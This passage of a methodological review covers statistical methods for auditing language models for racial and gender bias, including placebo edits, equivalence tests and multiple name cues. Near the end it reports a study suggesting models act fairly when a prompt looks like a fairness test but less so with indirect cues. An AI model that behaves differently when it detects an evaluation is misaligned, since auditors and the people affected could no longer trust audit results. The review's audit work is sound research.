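Yang and colleagues therefore counted the tokens that each edit changed and had GPT-5.2 write a paraphrase that changed nearly the same share. In one 58-token case, the gender swap changed a single token, so the paraphrase did too, turning a "somewhat intense" ache into a "fairly intense" one. The shares were within half a percentage point of each other for 98 percent of the gender edits in that dataset. The match was much worse for edits that rewrote most of a case, where the paraphrases usually changed too little.

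Flip rates can also miss changes in the model's probabilities. If the chance of a yes falls from 0.95 to 0.85, the most probable answer is still yes. The team's preferred measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, compares the two probability distributions directly:

$$\text{JSD}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k P_k \log_2\frac{P_k}{M_k} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k Q_k \log_2\frac{Q_k}{M_k}, \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q).$$

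The divergence runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap, and the fall from 0.95 to 0.85 gives about 0.02. For each case, the auditor calculates the divergence after the gender swap and subtracts the divergence after the paraphrase. A paired t-test then shows whether the average difference is above zero. In the team's simulations, this method detected effects that flip rates mostly missed, especially when the model gave nearly every case the same answer. Like the weighted average ratings in the geographic study, the method requires the model's probabilities.

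The team used these methods to reanalyse MedPerturb, a 2025 dataset whose creators had reported that gender and writing style influenced models more than they influenced human experts. Two Llama models answered three questions about each of 100 medical cases, such as whether the patient could manage at home. The edits swapped the patient's gender, removed it, added expressions of uncertainty or added colourful language. The team measured change in five ways, which made 120 tests. After correction for the number of tests, only five were significant, and all five tested colourful language on the smaller model. None of the gender edits had a significantly larger effect than a paraphrase.

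Comparing the edits only with repeated runs would have led to a different conclusion. In 14 of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model, the edit changed the answers more than resampling did, but in 12 of those 14 it did not change them significantly more than paraphrasing did. Part of the drop from 14 to 2 may be due to the two comparisons using different statistics.

The method can still detect a real effect. As a check, the team swapped the patient's gender and asked the models whether the patient was male. The answers flipped in 87 percent of cases for the smaller model and 96 percent for the larger.

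In another test, Qwen3-32B had to identify each person's profession from 4,472 short biographies of professors and nurses. Swapping the gender flipped only 0.7 percentage points more answers than paraphrasing did, because the model was usually too confident in its answer for the swap to change it. But in a regression that accounted for the direction of the swap, changing a man to a woman lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.49, which cuts the odds by almost 40 percent.

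### Is a paraphrase the right comparison?

The main argument for paraphrases is that they are convenient, since any prompt can be reworded and the size of the edit is easy to vary. But a paraphrase may change the meaning slightly, particularly in medicine, where a doctor might reasonably treat a "fairly intense" ache differently from a "somewhat intense" one. If so, some of the flips attributed to wording are reasonable responses to new information, and a gender effect has to be larger to be distinguished from the effect of rewording. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this problem.

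The choice of placebo can change which effects are significant. The team also tried adding a fixed sentence saying a family member had come to the appointment. Compared with this short addition, expressions of uncertainty and colourful language had many significant effects, probably because they changed far more of the text. The gender edits had no significant effects with either placebo.

A synonym also differs from a gender word because it adds no information about the person. An auditor could instead change a personal detail that shouldn't matter. Bellibatlu and colleagues include the patient's eye colour as one control. They include an invented nationality as another because a model may react to rare words. They recommend treating a disparity as credible only to the extent that it exceeds the largest effect from either control or from rerunning the unchanged input.

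*Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing* (2026) used the word "standing" as a placebo, putting it in the same position as "White" or "Black". Across five models, the average F1 score on a selection task rose by 0.025 with "White" and 0.102 with "Black", and fell by 0.008 with "standing". Adding a word doesn't by itself explain the result for "Black". But a single placebo word may have unusual effects, so testing several would be better.

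In audits that use names, another name from the same group can serve as a placebo. Young and Matthews gave each group two names. Gemma 3 12B gave patients called Greg Baker an average pain rating of 7.67 out of 10 and patients called Todd Walsh 7.77, although both names were meant to suggest White men. That 0.10 gap is almost as large as the biggest difference between White men and any other group in the same test, 0.12.

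Comparing a gender swap with a placebo paraphrase of matched length shows whether the swap changes outputs more than another edit of the same size. Comparing it with a placebo that uses an irrelevant personal detail shows whether gender affects outputs more than other facts about the person. Auditors should run both placebos if resources allow.

### When an audit finds nothing

Failing to find a significant gap doesn't show that there is none, and the same is true of a change in a correlation. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026), which examines claims that compressed models perform as well as the originals, notes that finding no significant difference often reflects only a lack of precision.

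The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true effect that an audit would have a good chance, usually 80 percent, of finding. For a gap with an approximately normal error, it is 2.8 times the standard error. A result must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant at the 5 percent level, and the true effect must be 0.84 standard errors beyond that for 80 percent of results to be significant.

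*Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) reports biases ranging from 1.5 to 6.0 percentage points, with an average of 3.4. An audit with a minimum detectable effect of 10 points would miss most biases of that size.

An equivalence test can show that a gap is small. The auditor chooses a margin, the largest gap too small to matter. The gap counts as equivalent to zero if its 90 percent confidence interval lies entirely within the margin in both directions. The interval is 90 percent rather than 95 because the test combines two one-sided tests at the 5 percent level, one for each end of the margin.

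Here are four made-up audits with a margin of 0.25 rating points:

| Gap | Standard error | Minimum detectable effect | 90 percent interval | Significant gap? | Within the margin? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.14 | −0.06 to 0.10 | No | Yes |
| 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.28 | −0.01 to 0.31 | No | No |
| 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.08 to 0.22 | Yes | Yes |
| 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.27 to 0.53 | Yes | No |

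The audit in the second row is inconclusive, but a report that gave only significance tests would describe it the same way as the first. The third row shows that a gap can be real but too small to matter by the auditor's own standard. This often happens with large samples. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) notes that with more than 11,000 paired trials, even a trivial effect would be statistically significant.

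That paper reports the smallest margin its data would support instead of choosing one. For an audit, this is the size of the gap plus 1.645 standard errors, or about 0.31 in the second row. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports similar figures but warns against calling them proof of equivalence. The figures show which effects the data rule out, but somebody still has to decide whether the remaining effects matter. The paper treats one of its own results, with a bound of 0.427 standard deviations, as inconclusive.

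A planted effect tests the audit more directly. The auditor might lower all of one group's ratings by 0.1 points and check whether the analysis finds the gap. The planted gap should be about as large as the bias in question. Vohra and Ravikiran, for instance, reliably recovered planted effects of 0.25 or more, but not ones as small as those in dispute. However, changing saved ratings tests only the statistics, not whether the prompts would have brought out a bias in the model.

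### Pain ratings and opioid decisions

Young and Matthews report most of these checks in one audit. They gave medical cases to 17 models, some of them under more than one setting, such as reasoning on and off, for a total of 24 configurations. The patients were White, Black, Hispanic or Asian men or women, identified by an explicit label or by name. They compared each of the other seven groups with White men on the same cases. They used six cases of their own and, for 17 of the configurations, 50 more from Q-Pain, a public dataset of pain cases written by a clinician.

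None of the 1,386 comparisons was significant after correction for the number of tests, but 672 of them, almost half, had no realistic chance of being significant because the study's design gave them only six cases. The test calculates how often the observed average would arise if each case's difference were equally likely to be positive or negative. Six cases allow only 64 combinations of signs, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/64, or 0.031, which is far too high to remain significant after the correction.

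The 50 Q-Pain cases are more informative. They provided 238 comparisons for each of three outcomes:

| Outcome | Within the wider margin | Within the narrower margin | Margin that covers all 238 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pain severity, 0 to 10 | 238 within 0.5 points | 237 within 0.25 points | 0.253 points |
| Opioid offered | 229 within 10 percentage points | 170 within 5 percentage points | 16.3 percentage points |
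| High dose recommended | 222 within 10 percentage points | 118 within 5 percentage points | 15.7 percentage points |

The severity results are strong evidence that any differences in these ratings were small. The opioid results are weaker evidence, because a difference of several percentage points in who gets pain relief could matter a lot across many patients. On the six original cases, the audit could not rule out differences of around 20 percentage points for the first four models. The team therefore says that it detected no difference in the opioid results, without claiming to have proved that there was none.

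Some of the apparent precision comes from answers that hardly varied. In nine of the 17 configurations, the model offered an opioid to White men at least 95 percent of the time, which left little room for any other group to be offered one more often. Llama 3.3 70B offered one every time, whoever the patient was. The formula gives it a minimum detectable effect of zero only because its answers never changed.

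Six differences remained significant under a less strict correction applied within a single configuration and outcome, and all six favoured Black patients. With reasoning on, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash offered opioids to Black men about 10 percentage points more often than to White men. With reasoning off, it rated Black men's pain 0.15 points higher than White men's. That difference was significant under the less strict correction, but it was also equivalent to zero within a margin of 0.25 points.

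### Equally sensitive is not unbiased

Studies with placebo edits can support the claim that a model is no more sensitive to gender than to rewording, which is different from the claim that the model is not biased.

Suppose a model scores 100 job applications. Changing the applicant from a man to a woman lowers every score by one point. Paraphrasing the application raises 50 scores by one point and lowers the other 50 by the same amount. The average size of the change is one point in both cases, so the model is equally sensitive to gender and wording. But changing the gender lowers the average score by one point, while paraphrasing leaves it unchanged. Flip rates and Jensen–Shannon divergences don't measure the direction of a change, so they can't distinguish these cases.

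The problem may affect one of the reanalyses by Yang and colleagues, who tested Llama 3.1 70B on DiscrimEval, a set of decisions about people of different ages, genders and races. Describing the person as Black instead of White raised the log-odds of a yes by 1.00 on average, enough to move a probability from 50 to 73 percent. None of the 14 demographic changes had a significantly larger effect than a paraphrase, but the tests compared the sizes of the shifts in the model's answers and ignored their directions. If the paraphrases shifted answers towards yes about as often as towards no, the average shift of 1.00 could still be bias in favour of Black people. A natural follow-up is to subtract the average signed shift after paraphrasing from the average signed shift after the demographic change.

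A model can also be much more sensitive to gender than to wording without being biased, since a patient's sex is relevant to many diagnoses. The placebo comparison can't show which changes in output are appropriate, so Yang and colleagues had to decide that separately when they removed questions where gender mattered.

Even the claim that gender swaps and paraphrases flip answers equally often needs an equivalence test. On MedQA, gender swaps flipped 14.9 percent of answers and paraphrases flipped 14.1 percent. The one-sided p-value of 0.27 for this 0.8-point difference implies a standard error of roughly 1.3 points, so the 90 percent interval runs from about −1.4 to 3.0 points. Gender swaps might flip slightly fewer answers than paraphrases, or up to three points more, which would be about a fifth of all the flips gender swaps produced.

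## Replacing names, addresses and other group cues

In Young and Matthews's audit, swapping one White man's name for another changed the average pain rating nearly as much as any change of group did. An auditor who had tried only one of those names could easily have mistaken the effect of that name for an effect of race. Auditors can check for this by changing the cue while keeping the group the same. The narrowest check uses another name from the same list. A wider one uses a second list of names, and a still wider one uses a different kind of cue, such as dialect instead of a name.

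### What a name carries besides race

*An Empirical Justification for the Use of Racially Distinctive Names* (2017) defends audits that signal race through names and states the assumption behind them, that a name affects people's responses only through the race they attribute to the person. Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues (2022), in *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class*, checked this assumption with data from five studies and found that the names also signal class. If a model rates Lakisha Washington below Emily Walsh, an auditor can't tell from those two names alone whether the model reacted to race, class or both.

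*Signaling Race, Ethnicity, and Gender with Names* (Elder and Hayes, 2023) provides ratings of perceived race for 1,000 common American first names and 21 last names, and rates 336 of the first names on 26 social and personal characteristics. Instead of guessing what a name suggests, auditors can use ratings like these to choose Black-sounding and White-sounding names that people place in the same social class, or to control for perceived class in a regression. But the ratings reflect human impressions, and a model's associations with the names may differ.

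Even names from carefully sourced lists can signal more than race and gender. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) took names from three published sources, 50 for each combination of race and gender. One list of Black women's names includes Bessie, Hattie and Minnie, and another includes Jamyra and Taniyah. Many Americans would guess that the women on the first list are several decades older than those on the second. The White men's names include Yitzchok, Kacper and Vasilios, and the Black men's names include Mamadou and Ibrahima. These may suggest a religion or an immigrant family as much as a race.

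Names also differ in how often they appear in a model's training data. Models process text in pieces called tokens, and a rare name is often split into several while a common one is a single token. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) lists token length among the features that earlier researchers found to affect results. Researchers can control for rarity by including rare names that don't signal the group. Abdullah X did this with ten rare Chilean surnames that carry no particular status. When forced to guess, all eight models linked the elite surnames with prestigious schools and universities more strongly than the rare surnames without status, so rarity alone doesn't explain the association.

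For some groups, names are hardly usable as cues. Vedula, Anghan and colleagues (2026) point out in *ImplicitBBQ* that no name reliably signals age or socioeconomic status, that Jean is a woman's name in English and a man's in French, and that Sameer suggests a Hindu in some communities and a Muslim in others.

### Why one name per group isn't enough

Suppose an auditor collects many ratings for each name. Rating $i$ of name $j$ is

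$$y_{ij} = \mu + \beta g_j + u_j + e_{ij},$$

where $\mu$ is the average for the first group, $g_j$ is 0 for that group and 1 for the second, $\beta$ is the gap between the groups, $u_j$ is whatever is peculiar to that name, and $e_{ij}$ is random variation between answers. With one name per group, the observed difference is $\beta + u_2 - u_1$ plus noise. More answers shrink the noise but leave $u_2 - u_1$ untouched, so the auditor can't separate the group from the name.

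A random-effects model treats the $u_j$ as draws from a distribution with standard deviation $\sigma_u$. If there are $J$ names per group, $n$ answers per name, and answers vary with standard deviation $\sigma_e$, the standard error of the gap is

$$\sqrt{2\left(\frac{\sigma_u^2}{J} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{Jn}\right)}.$$

Here is what it comes to with 1,000 answers per group, $\sigma_u$ = 0.1 and $\sigma_e$ = 1:

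| Names per group | Answers per name | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.148 |
| 2 | 500 | 0.110 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.063 |
| 40 | 25 | 0.050 |

An analysis that ignored the names would give 0.045 in every row. With one name per group, even a million answers per name would only lower the true figure to 0.141. Spreading the same total number of answers over more names lowers it considerably. If every name has the same number of answers, the auditor can average the ratings for each name and run an ordinary t-test on the averages instead of using random-effects software.

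Leave-one-name-out analysis shows whether a single name is responsible for the gap. The auditor drops each name in turn and recalculates. Take these invented averages:

| White-sounding | Rating | Black-sounding | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emily | 3.9 | Lakisha | 3.8 |
| Jill | 3.8 | Ebony | 3.9 |
| Laura | 4.0 | Keisha | 3.8 |
| Anne | 3.9 | Tamika | 3.1 |

The group means are 3.90 and 3.65, a gap of 0.25. Without Tamika the gap is 0.07, while dropping any other name leaves it between 0.22 and 0.33. The t-test on the eight averages gives $t$ = 1.3, so these names are poor evidence of a group effect. The results might still be good evidence that something about the name "Tamika" affects the model's output, and the auditor could test similar names to find out what.

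Some recent audits use very large pools of names. Keita and colleagues used between 670 and 1,452 full names for each group and put each name on at most 12 résumés, because with only a handful of names, the effect of the group would be confounded with the effects of those particular names. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) uses 320 first names, 40 for each of eight groups, and gives men and women of the same race the same surname.

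However many names a study uses, its confidence intervals reflect the choice of names only if the analysis accounts for variation between them. Gao and colleagues picked names at random from established lists but calculated their confidence intervals by resampling job postings. Their interval for GPT-3.5's gap, 1.82 to 2.43 percentage points, therefore includes the uncertainty from sampling postings but not from sampling names. Suppose they had 20 names per group, and callback rates differed between names of the same group with a standard deviation of two points. The names alone would then add a standard error of 0.63 points, and the interval would run from about 0.8 to 3.4. GPT-3.5's gap would still be significant, but the 1.04-point gaps in favour of Black-sounding names that they found for DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5-397B would not be. The number of names and the standard deviation are guesses,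 but the team could calculate the real figures from its data.

Name-level analysis accounts for quirks that vary from name to name, but it doesn't separate race from class if most of the Black-sounding names suggest a poorer family than the White-sounding ones do. $\beta$ then includes the effect of class, and adding more names of the same sort makes the estimate more precise without removing that effect.

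### Addresses and postcodes

An address signals race, income and distance from the workplace. Replacing a street in a mostly White suburb with one in a mostly Black part of the city probably changes all three, and a recruiter might have a defensible reason to care about a two-hour commute.

Sometimes a neighbourhood's racial makeup is almost impossible to separate from its crime rate. Nguyen and Lin had this problem in Chicago, where the share of Black residents correlates with the violent-crime rate at 0.75, and only about eight pairs of neighbourhoods had similar crime but very different shares of Black residents. In Los Angeles, they could control for household income as well as crime. With both held equal, GPT-4o-mini rated a neighbourhood with 78 percent Hispanic residents 1.14 points less safe at night than one with 11 percent.

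They also swapped the cities for every neighbourhood, so that GPT-4o-mini rated "the Englewood neighborhood of Los Angeles", for example, although Englewood is in Chicago. The new ratings had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the originals, so the model was apparently responding to the neighbourhood's name regardless of the city in the prompt. In Los Angeles, controlling for a neighbourhood's fame, measured by Wikipedia page views and how often its name occurs in a large body of training text, barely changed the result. Stating each neighbourhood's true crime ranking in the prompt also didn't remove the link between its rating and its residents' ethnicity.

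Auditors can also give the neighbourhood's characteristics instead of an address. Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) audited mortgage decisions this way in *Hidden in the Reasons*. They took real applications that lenders had denied in 2023, all from census tracts with many Black, Hispanic or Asian residents. They paired each with a version that had the same income, loan, debts and loan-to-value ratio, but the figures for a mostly White tract in the same metropolitan area. The two tracts' incomes, relative to the area's median, had to be within 10 percent of each other. This produced 8,373 pairs, covering all three groups in each of five states. Four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters decided whether to approve each version and gave reasons for any denial.

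| Model | Average gap in denials, points | Combinations with more denials for the minority tract | Combinations with more reasons per denial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.0 | 15 | 14 |
| Llama-Open-Finance-8B | 8.8 | 13 | 13 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.1 | 11 | 8 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.6 | 2 | 12 |

The last two columns count statistically significant differences. The largest gap was 20.6 points, for Llama-3.1-8B and Hispanic tracts in New York. Mistral's decisions were almost the same for the two versions, but its explanations differed, which an audit of denial rates alone would have missed. Among applications from Hispanic tracts in New York that Mistral denied in both versions, the stated reason was the catch-all "Other" for 51.3 percent of the minority-tract versions and 7.7 percent of the White-tract versions.

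The design controls for income and keeps both versions in one housing market. It is less realistic, though, because the prompt states the tract's minority percentage as a number, which is closer to an explicit label than to an address. Agarwal and colleagues also warn that the prompts lacked credit scores and savings, so the models may have relied more on the neighbourhood than they would with a full application. A natural follow-up would use real streets from four kinds of neighbourhood (richer and poorer, mostly White and mostly minority), all about equally far from the lender or employer. Each kind needs several streets, for the same reason that each group needs several names.

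Auditors who use real records, instead of assigning the cues themselves, may have to estimate each person's race. A standard method combines the person's surname with the racial makeup of their neighbourhood. *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records* (2026) reports that among North Carolina's Black voters, this method's errors rise sharply with neighbourhood income. The method tends to label better-off Black people in mostly White areas as White, so a comparison based on its labels partly compares rich people with poor people. Language models given the same task did not show this trend.

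Results can also vary by city, so an audit of a single city can miss part of the pattern. Samad, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *The Geography of Algorithmic Judgment*, reversed the usual arrangement by stating a home buyer's race and having seven models recommend postcodes in Chicago, Houston, Los Angeles and New York. When the prompt gave no other information about the buyer, in each city at least one model steered Black buyers towards postcodes with more Black residents, and at least one steered White buyers towards postcodes with more White residents. When buyers also stated their preferences, the pattern for Black buyers held in most cities but not in Houston, and recommendations for Hispanic buyers sometimes changed direction.

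### Four ways to signal the same group

Tonneau and colleagues tested whether different cues for the same group lead to the same conclusion. They took 501 requests for advice, written as if by a user, and expanded them to 14,440. The requests asked whether to see a doctor about a symptom, what starting salary to ask for, or whether an employer or landlord, say, was breaking the law. None of the right answers depended on the user's race or gender. The team then signalled race in four ways:

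- **Names.** A note told the model the user's first name, from one of the three lists.
- **Dialect.** GPT-5 nano rewrote the request in African American Vernacular English, and a native speaker checked every component.
- **Conversation history.** The request followed an earlier chat between a real Black or White user and a model, from one of two datasets.
- **Explicit labels.** A note stated the user's race, gender or both.

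With all the variations, this made 14.8 million prompts, which went to Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and GPT-5.2.

For every request, the team calculated how much the model's answer with each cue differed from its answer without any cue. They then correlated these differences across requests to see whether two cues for the same group changed the same answers in the same way.

| Cues compared, same race | Average correlation |
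|---|---|
| One name list with another | 0.99 |
| One set of conversations with the other | 0.92 |
| Names with explicit labels | 0.84 |
| Conversations with other cues | 0.70 |
| Dialect with other cues | 0.49 |

The shifts correlated at 0.99 across the three name lists, although the lists share very few names. But the shifts for Black names and for White names also correlated at about 0.99 with each other, so most of the agreement between lists must be the effect of giving the model any name at all. Getting the same pattern from a second name list therefore tests very little about whether the racial effect is robust. Across all the cues, the correlation was 0.98 when the same type of cue signalled a different race, and 0.66 when a different type of cue signalled the same race.

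The team also calculated the ratio of outcomes for Black users to those for White users. GPT-5.2's ratio for medical advice ranged from 0.993 to 1.077 depending on the cue, so one auditor might report that it sends Black users to the doctor slightly less often than White users, and another that it sends them nearly 8 percent more often. In eight of the nine combinations of task and model, at least two cues gave ratios on opposite sides of 1, with 95 percent intervals that didn't overlap. The count for gender was also eight of nine.

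To estimate how often an auditor using one cue would be wrong, Tonneau and colleagues took the majority verdict across cues in each combination and counted the cues that disagreed with it. For race, 23 of 71 cues disagreed (32.4 percent), and for gender 22.6 percent did. They describe this as the share of audits that would misstate the direction of the difference, which is a little too strong. One of the three possible verdicts was no difference, so some of the 23 cues would have missed a gap or found a spurious one without reversing its direction. Some of the reversals are also tiny. GPT-5.2's salary ratios ranged from 0.999 to 1.018, and it would take a very large sample to distinguish 0.999 from 1.

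Dialect gave a different result from the majority of cues in six of the nine combinations, and conversation history did in five, while names rarely did. This may overstate how well names agree with other cues, since three of the seven or eight cues in each combination were name lists and counted towards the majority.

Random variation doesn't explain the differences. When the team ran GPT-5.2 five times on a subset of the prompts, the spread between cues was 5 to 18 times as large as the variation between runs.

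### Whether the model notices the group

Tonneau and colleagues propose two reasons why the cues disagree, and the first is that some of them barely register as signals of race. They showed each model the same prompts and asked it to classify the user as Black, White or unknown. These are the percentages of prompts with a Black cue that the models classified as Black:

| Cue | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 2 7B | GPT-5.2 |
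|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit label | 99.4 | 65.1 | 99.3 |
| Dialect | 14.5 | 0.0 | 9.7 |
| Names, three lists | 4.7 to 11.2 | 0.0 | 8.6 to 35.6 |
| Conversation history, two sets | 0.1 to 1.7 | 0.0 | 0.2 |

Without any cue, Llama and OLMo took almost every user to be White, while GPT-5.2 usually answered "unknown". When an audit of Llama or OLMo compares Black-sounding with White-sounding names, the model therefore takes most users in both groups to be White. If the audit finds no gap, the model may treat the two groups alike, or it may not have inferred race from the names. The auditor can check by asking the model to classify the people in the prompts, though its answer isn't direct evidence of what it used in the original task.

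GPT-5.2 recognised 35.6 percent of Black users as Black when their names came from one list, but only 8.6 percent when the names came from another. The two lists' effects on its advice were still almost perfectly correlated, so lists can have similar patterns of effects even when one signals race much more strongly.

A group is easier to recognise when a document contains several cues to it. Keita and colleagues gave each résumé a name, pronouns, a line about memberships and languages, and descriptive wording. In a check on 504 résumés, four models identified the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions correctly at least 98.5 percent of the time. They identified the White versions only 8 percent of the time, and mostly answered that the group couldn't be determined. A White version may therefore work as an unmarked baseline rather than a signal that the applicant is White.

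A strong association doesn't guarantee an effect on decisions. Abdullah X found that Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash rated a high-status education 62 points more probable for elite Chilean surnames than for common ones, yet scored matched candidates almost identically. The strength of the association correlated at only 0.20 with its effect on decisions, though this estimate is very imprecise because it comes from only eight models.

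### What else the cue changes

The second reason is that cues alter the text in ways unrelated to race. Tonneau and colleagues measured this with the Flesch–Kincaid grade level, which uses word and sentence length to estimate how many years of school a reader needs. The original requests averaged grade 6.1. Conversation history raised that by about five grades, names and labels raised it by one or two, and dialect lowered it by 0.7. Conversation history also made the average prompt four to seven times as long and far more positive in tone.

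In regressions on the models' answers, grade level was significant in all nine combinations of task and model. The race that the model inferred was significant in seven, and in those it had a larger effect than the race the cue was meant to signal. For GPT-5.2's salary advice, being classified as Black was associated with a recommendation about $1,240 higher, and each extra grade level with one about $250 lower. The five grades that a conversation adds would offset nearly all of that difference. These results are only associations, and in the other two models, higher grade levels were associated with higher salary recommendations.

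A cue can change a model's output even when the model doesn't identify the user's race. OLMo never classified a user as Black from dialect, but its differences between dialect and standard English were the largest of any model, with ratios of 1.04, 1.08 and 0.92 on the three tasks. It is debatable whether this counts as racial bias. The model seems to have responded to how the request was written, but the people who write that way are mostly Black, and they would get different advice regardless of the mechanism.

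When a cue has separable parts, the auditor can vary them independently. Keita and colleagues used résumés for men that had a man's name, "Mr.", "he/him" and words such as "decisive", while those for women had words such as "empathetic". Five models estimated salaries for them in two roles, as a regular recruiter and as a senior human-resources expert. The men's versions got higher estimates in all ten combinations of model and role, by 1.0 to 2.8 percent. The team then crossed the two parts on 300 of the résumés, so that some men were "empathetic" and some women "decisive", and tested them with four of the models. The masculine wording raised the estimate in all eight combinations, but the name, title and pronouns did so in only four, where they accounted for between a third and three fifths of the gap. Attributing the whole gap in the first test to a man's name would therefore have overstated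 the name's effect considerably.

### From explicit labels to hints

Developers train models not to discriminate, and the training may work best when a prompt names a group. Several teams have tested this by replacing explicit labels with indirect cues.

Vedula and colleagues rewrote questions from the Bias Benchmark for QA, a test in which the right answer is often that there isn't enough information. They replaced labels such as "Muslim" with hints, such as saying that "Person A" prays namaz. They asked 110 people what each of 140 hints suggested and kept the 60 on which people substantially agreed. They dropped race because none of the hints for it passed. Across the open-weight models they tested, bias on the unanswerable questions was more than six times as high with hints as with labels. For instance, Llama 3.1 8B declined to answer a question about "a Muslim" or about Mohammed but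 gave the stereotyped answer when the question was about a person who prays five times a day.

Pelosio, Batra and colleagues (2025), in *Obscured but Not Erased*, got a different result when they adapted the same benchmark by replacing nationalities with typical first names, ten for each of 68 nationalities. On the unanswerable questions, GPT-4o made 68 percent as many errors with names as with nationality labels, and GPT-4o-mini made 76 percent as many. The names probably signalled nationality less clearly. As Pelosio and colleagues acknowledge, many names are used in more than one country, and Mohammed is now among the most common names for newborns in the United Kingdom. So indirect cues don't always reveal more bias, and a drop in errors after switching to names may only mean that the model didn't connect the names with the nationalities.

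To rule that out, the auditor has to make sure the model knows the group in both versions. Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov did this with logic puzzles in *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026). Models chose between two courses of action in everyday dilemmas, one of which was better for a particular person. In one version the prompt stated the person's race and gender, and in the other the model had to deduce them from clues such as "A and C have the same race". With the hardest puzzles, the rate at which models switched to the option that harmed the person rose by 4.4 percentage points on average, while the rate of switches in the person's favour rose by 0.9 points. Twelve of the 13 models in the main analysis got the race and gender right more than 93 percent of the time, and the shift persisted when the team counted only the cases with correct deductions.

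Shafiei and colleagues argue that the models behave fairly when a prompt looks like a fairness test. That could be right, but solving a puzzle might itself change a model's moral choices. They reply that a general disturbance would have affected both kinds of switch. A puzzle about something irrelevant, such as the colour of each person's shirt, would test this more directly.

### Which cues an audit needs

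A good argument against using every kind of cue in every audit is that some systems receive only a few of them. A résumé-screening system receives names, addresses and memberships. It may never receive a paragraph of dialect, and nobody labels applicants by race for it. If it rejects people called Lakisha more often, they lose interviews whether the cause is race, class or the number of tokens in the name. On this view, the auditor should measure the effect of the particular cue, and it is irrelevant whether other cues give different results. Tonneau and colleagues partly agree, since they recommend choosing cues that real users employ and doubt that race has one underlying effect for all the cues to reveal.

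The argument works best for a system with a narrow, known input. A general chatbot meets all four kinds of cue, and its average treatment of a group depends on how common each one is. Suppose that 30 percent of a group's conversations reveal a name, 10 percent are in dialect and the rest reveal nothing. If names lower the rate of some favourable answer by one percentage point and dialect raises it by four, the average effect is

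$$0.3 \times (-1) + 0.1 \times 4 = +0.1 \text{ points}.$$

That is close to zero, although hardly anyone who reveals a cue gets neutral treatment. Tonneau and colleagues sensibly advise reporting each cue separately, along with the range.

Despite this argument, an auditor still needs to do the narrower checks. An employer that screens only by résumé can reasonably leave out dialect. But its applicants will have thousands of different names and addresses, so an auditor who tests only one name per group will learn little about how the system will treat them.

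## Changing the wording, format and context around the cue

After choosing a set of names, an auditor still has to decide how to write the rest of the prompt. It could ask the model to rate applicants one at a time or rank several together, name a criterion or leave the criterion unspecified, and describe the case in one line or several pages. To check whether a finding depends on these choices, the auditor keeps the names and changes the rest of the prompt.

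### Rating alone and ranking side by side

*FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) tests whether the format of the question changes the result. Lukk wrote 75 appeals for help with medical bills, rent or education, modelled on real GoFundMe fundraisers. Each appeared under names suggesting White, Black, Hispanic or Asian men and women. Fourteen models rated single appeals from 1 to 5 for priority, ranked groups of appeals, and divided $10,000 among the appeals in a group.

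| Compared with White claimants | Rating, in points | Ranking, in positions |
|---|---|---|
| Black | +0.09 | No detectable difference |
| Hispanic | +0.06 | −0.044 |
| Asian | +0.05 | −0.067 |

The interval for the Hispanic ranking just includes zero, so only Asian claimants clearly went from an advantage to a disadvantage. The effects are also small, since a penalty of 0.067 positions amounts to losing one place in every 15 rankings.

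The models divided money differently depending on how obvious the comparison was. In what Lukk calls transparent bundles, the appeals were identical except for the name, and the median model gave every claimant the same amount every time. In disguised bundles, each name came with a different story, and Lukk rotated the pairings so that no group got the better stories overall. The median model split the money equally in 2 percent of the disguised bundles that varied race, and the average gap between White and other claimants rose from $36 to $121.

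Some of that rise could be noise. Lukk averaged the sizes of the models' gaps, ignoring their direction, so random gaps in opposite directions don't cancel out. The average size of a purely random gap is about 0.8 times its standard error. If each model's gap had a standard error of $150, the average would be about $120 even with no bias. The real standard errors may be much smaller, but Lukk could settle the question with a placebo test that gives all four stories names from the same group, assigns them to arbitrary "groups" and measures the gaps.

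### The same test in hiring, lending and triage

Vohra and Ravikiran included such a placebo when they tested whether Lukk's reversal also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They used 12 synthetic profiles for each domain and presented each profile under the same 40 names Lukk had used. Five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, rated single profiles from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions about them and ranked them in groups of four. This took 40,726 requests, including the follow-up checks.

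The rankings used four kinds of bundle, with 150 of each per domain:

| Bundle | What differs between the four applicants | Share of bundles tied |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic, matched | Only the name, one from each racial group | 100% |
| Irrelevant detail, matched | A hobby or neighbourhood, with names from one group | 100% |
| Demographic, disguised | The whole profile, with one name from each racial group | 0% |
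| Placebo, disguised | The whole profile, with names from one group | 0% |

The models tied every matched bundle, so those bundles can't reveal a preference. All the evidence about ranking therefore comes from the disguised bundles. The placebo version shows how often the design finds a gap where none exists.

The team compared Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants with White ones, and women with men, in three domains and three formats. None of these 36 contrasts was significant after correction for the number of tests. How much that rules out depends on the domain. In this table, the last two columns give the minimum detectable effects:

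| Domain | Black minus White, rating points | Detectable rating gap | Detectable ranking gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | +0.047 | 0.064 | 0.251 positions |
| Lending | +0.045 | 0.042 | 0.132 positions |
| Triage | +0.003 | 0.026 | 0.232 positions |

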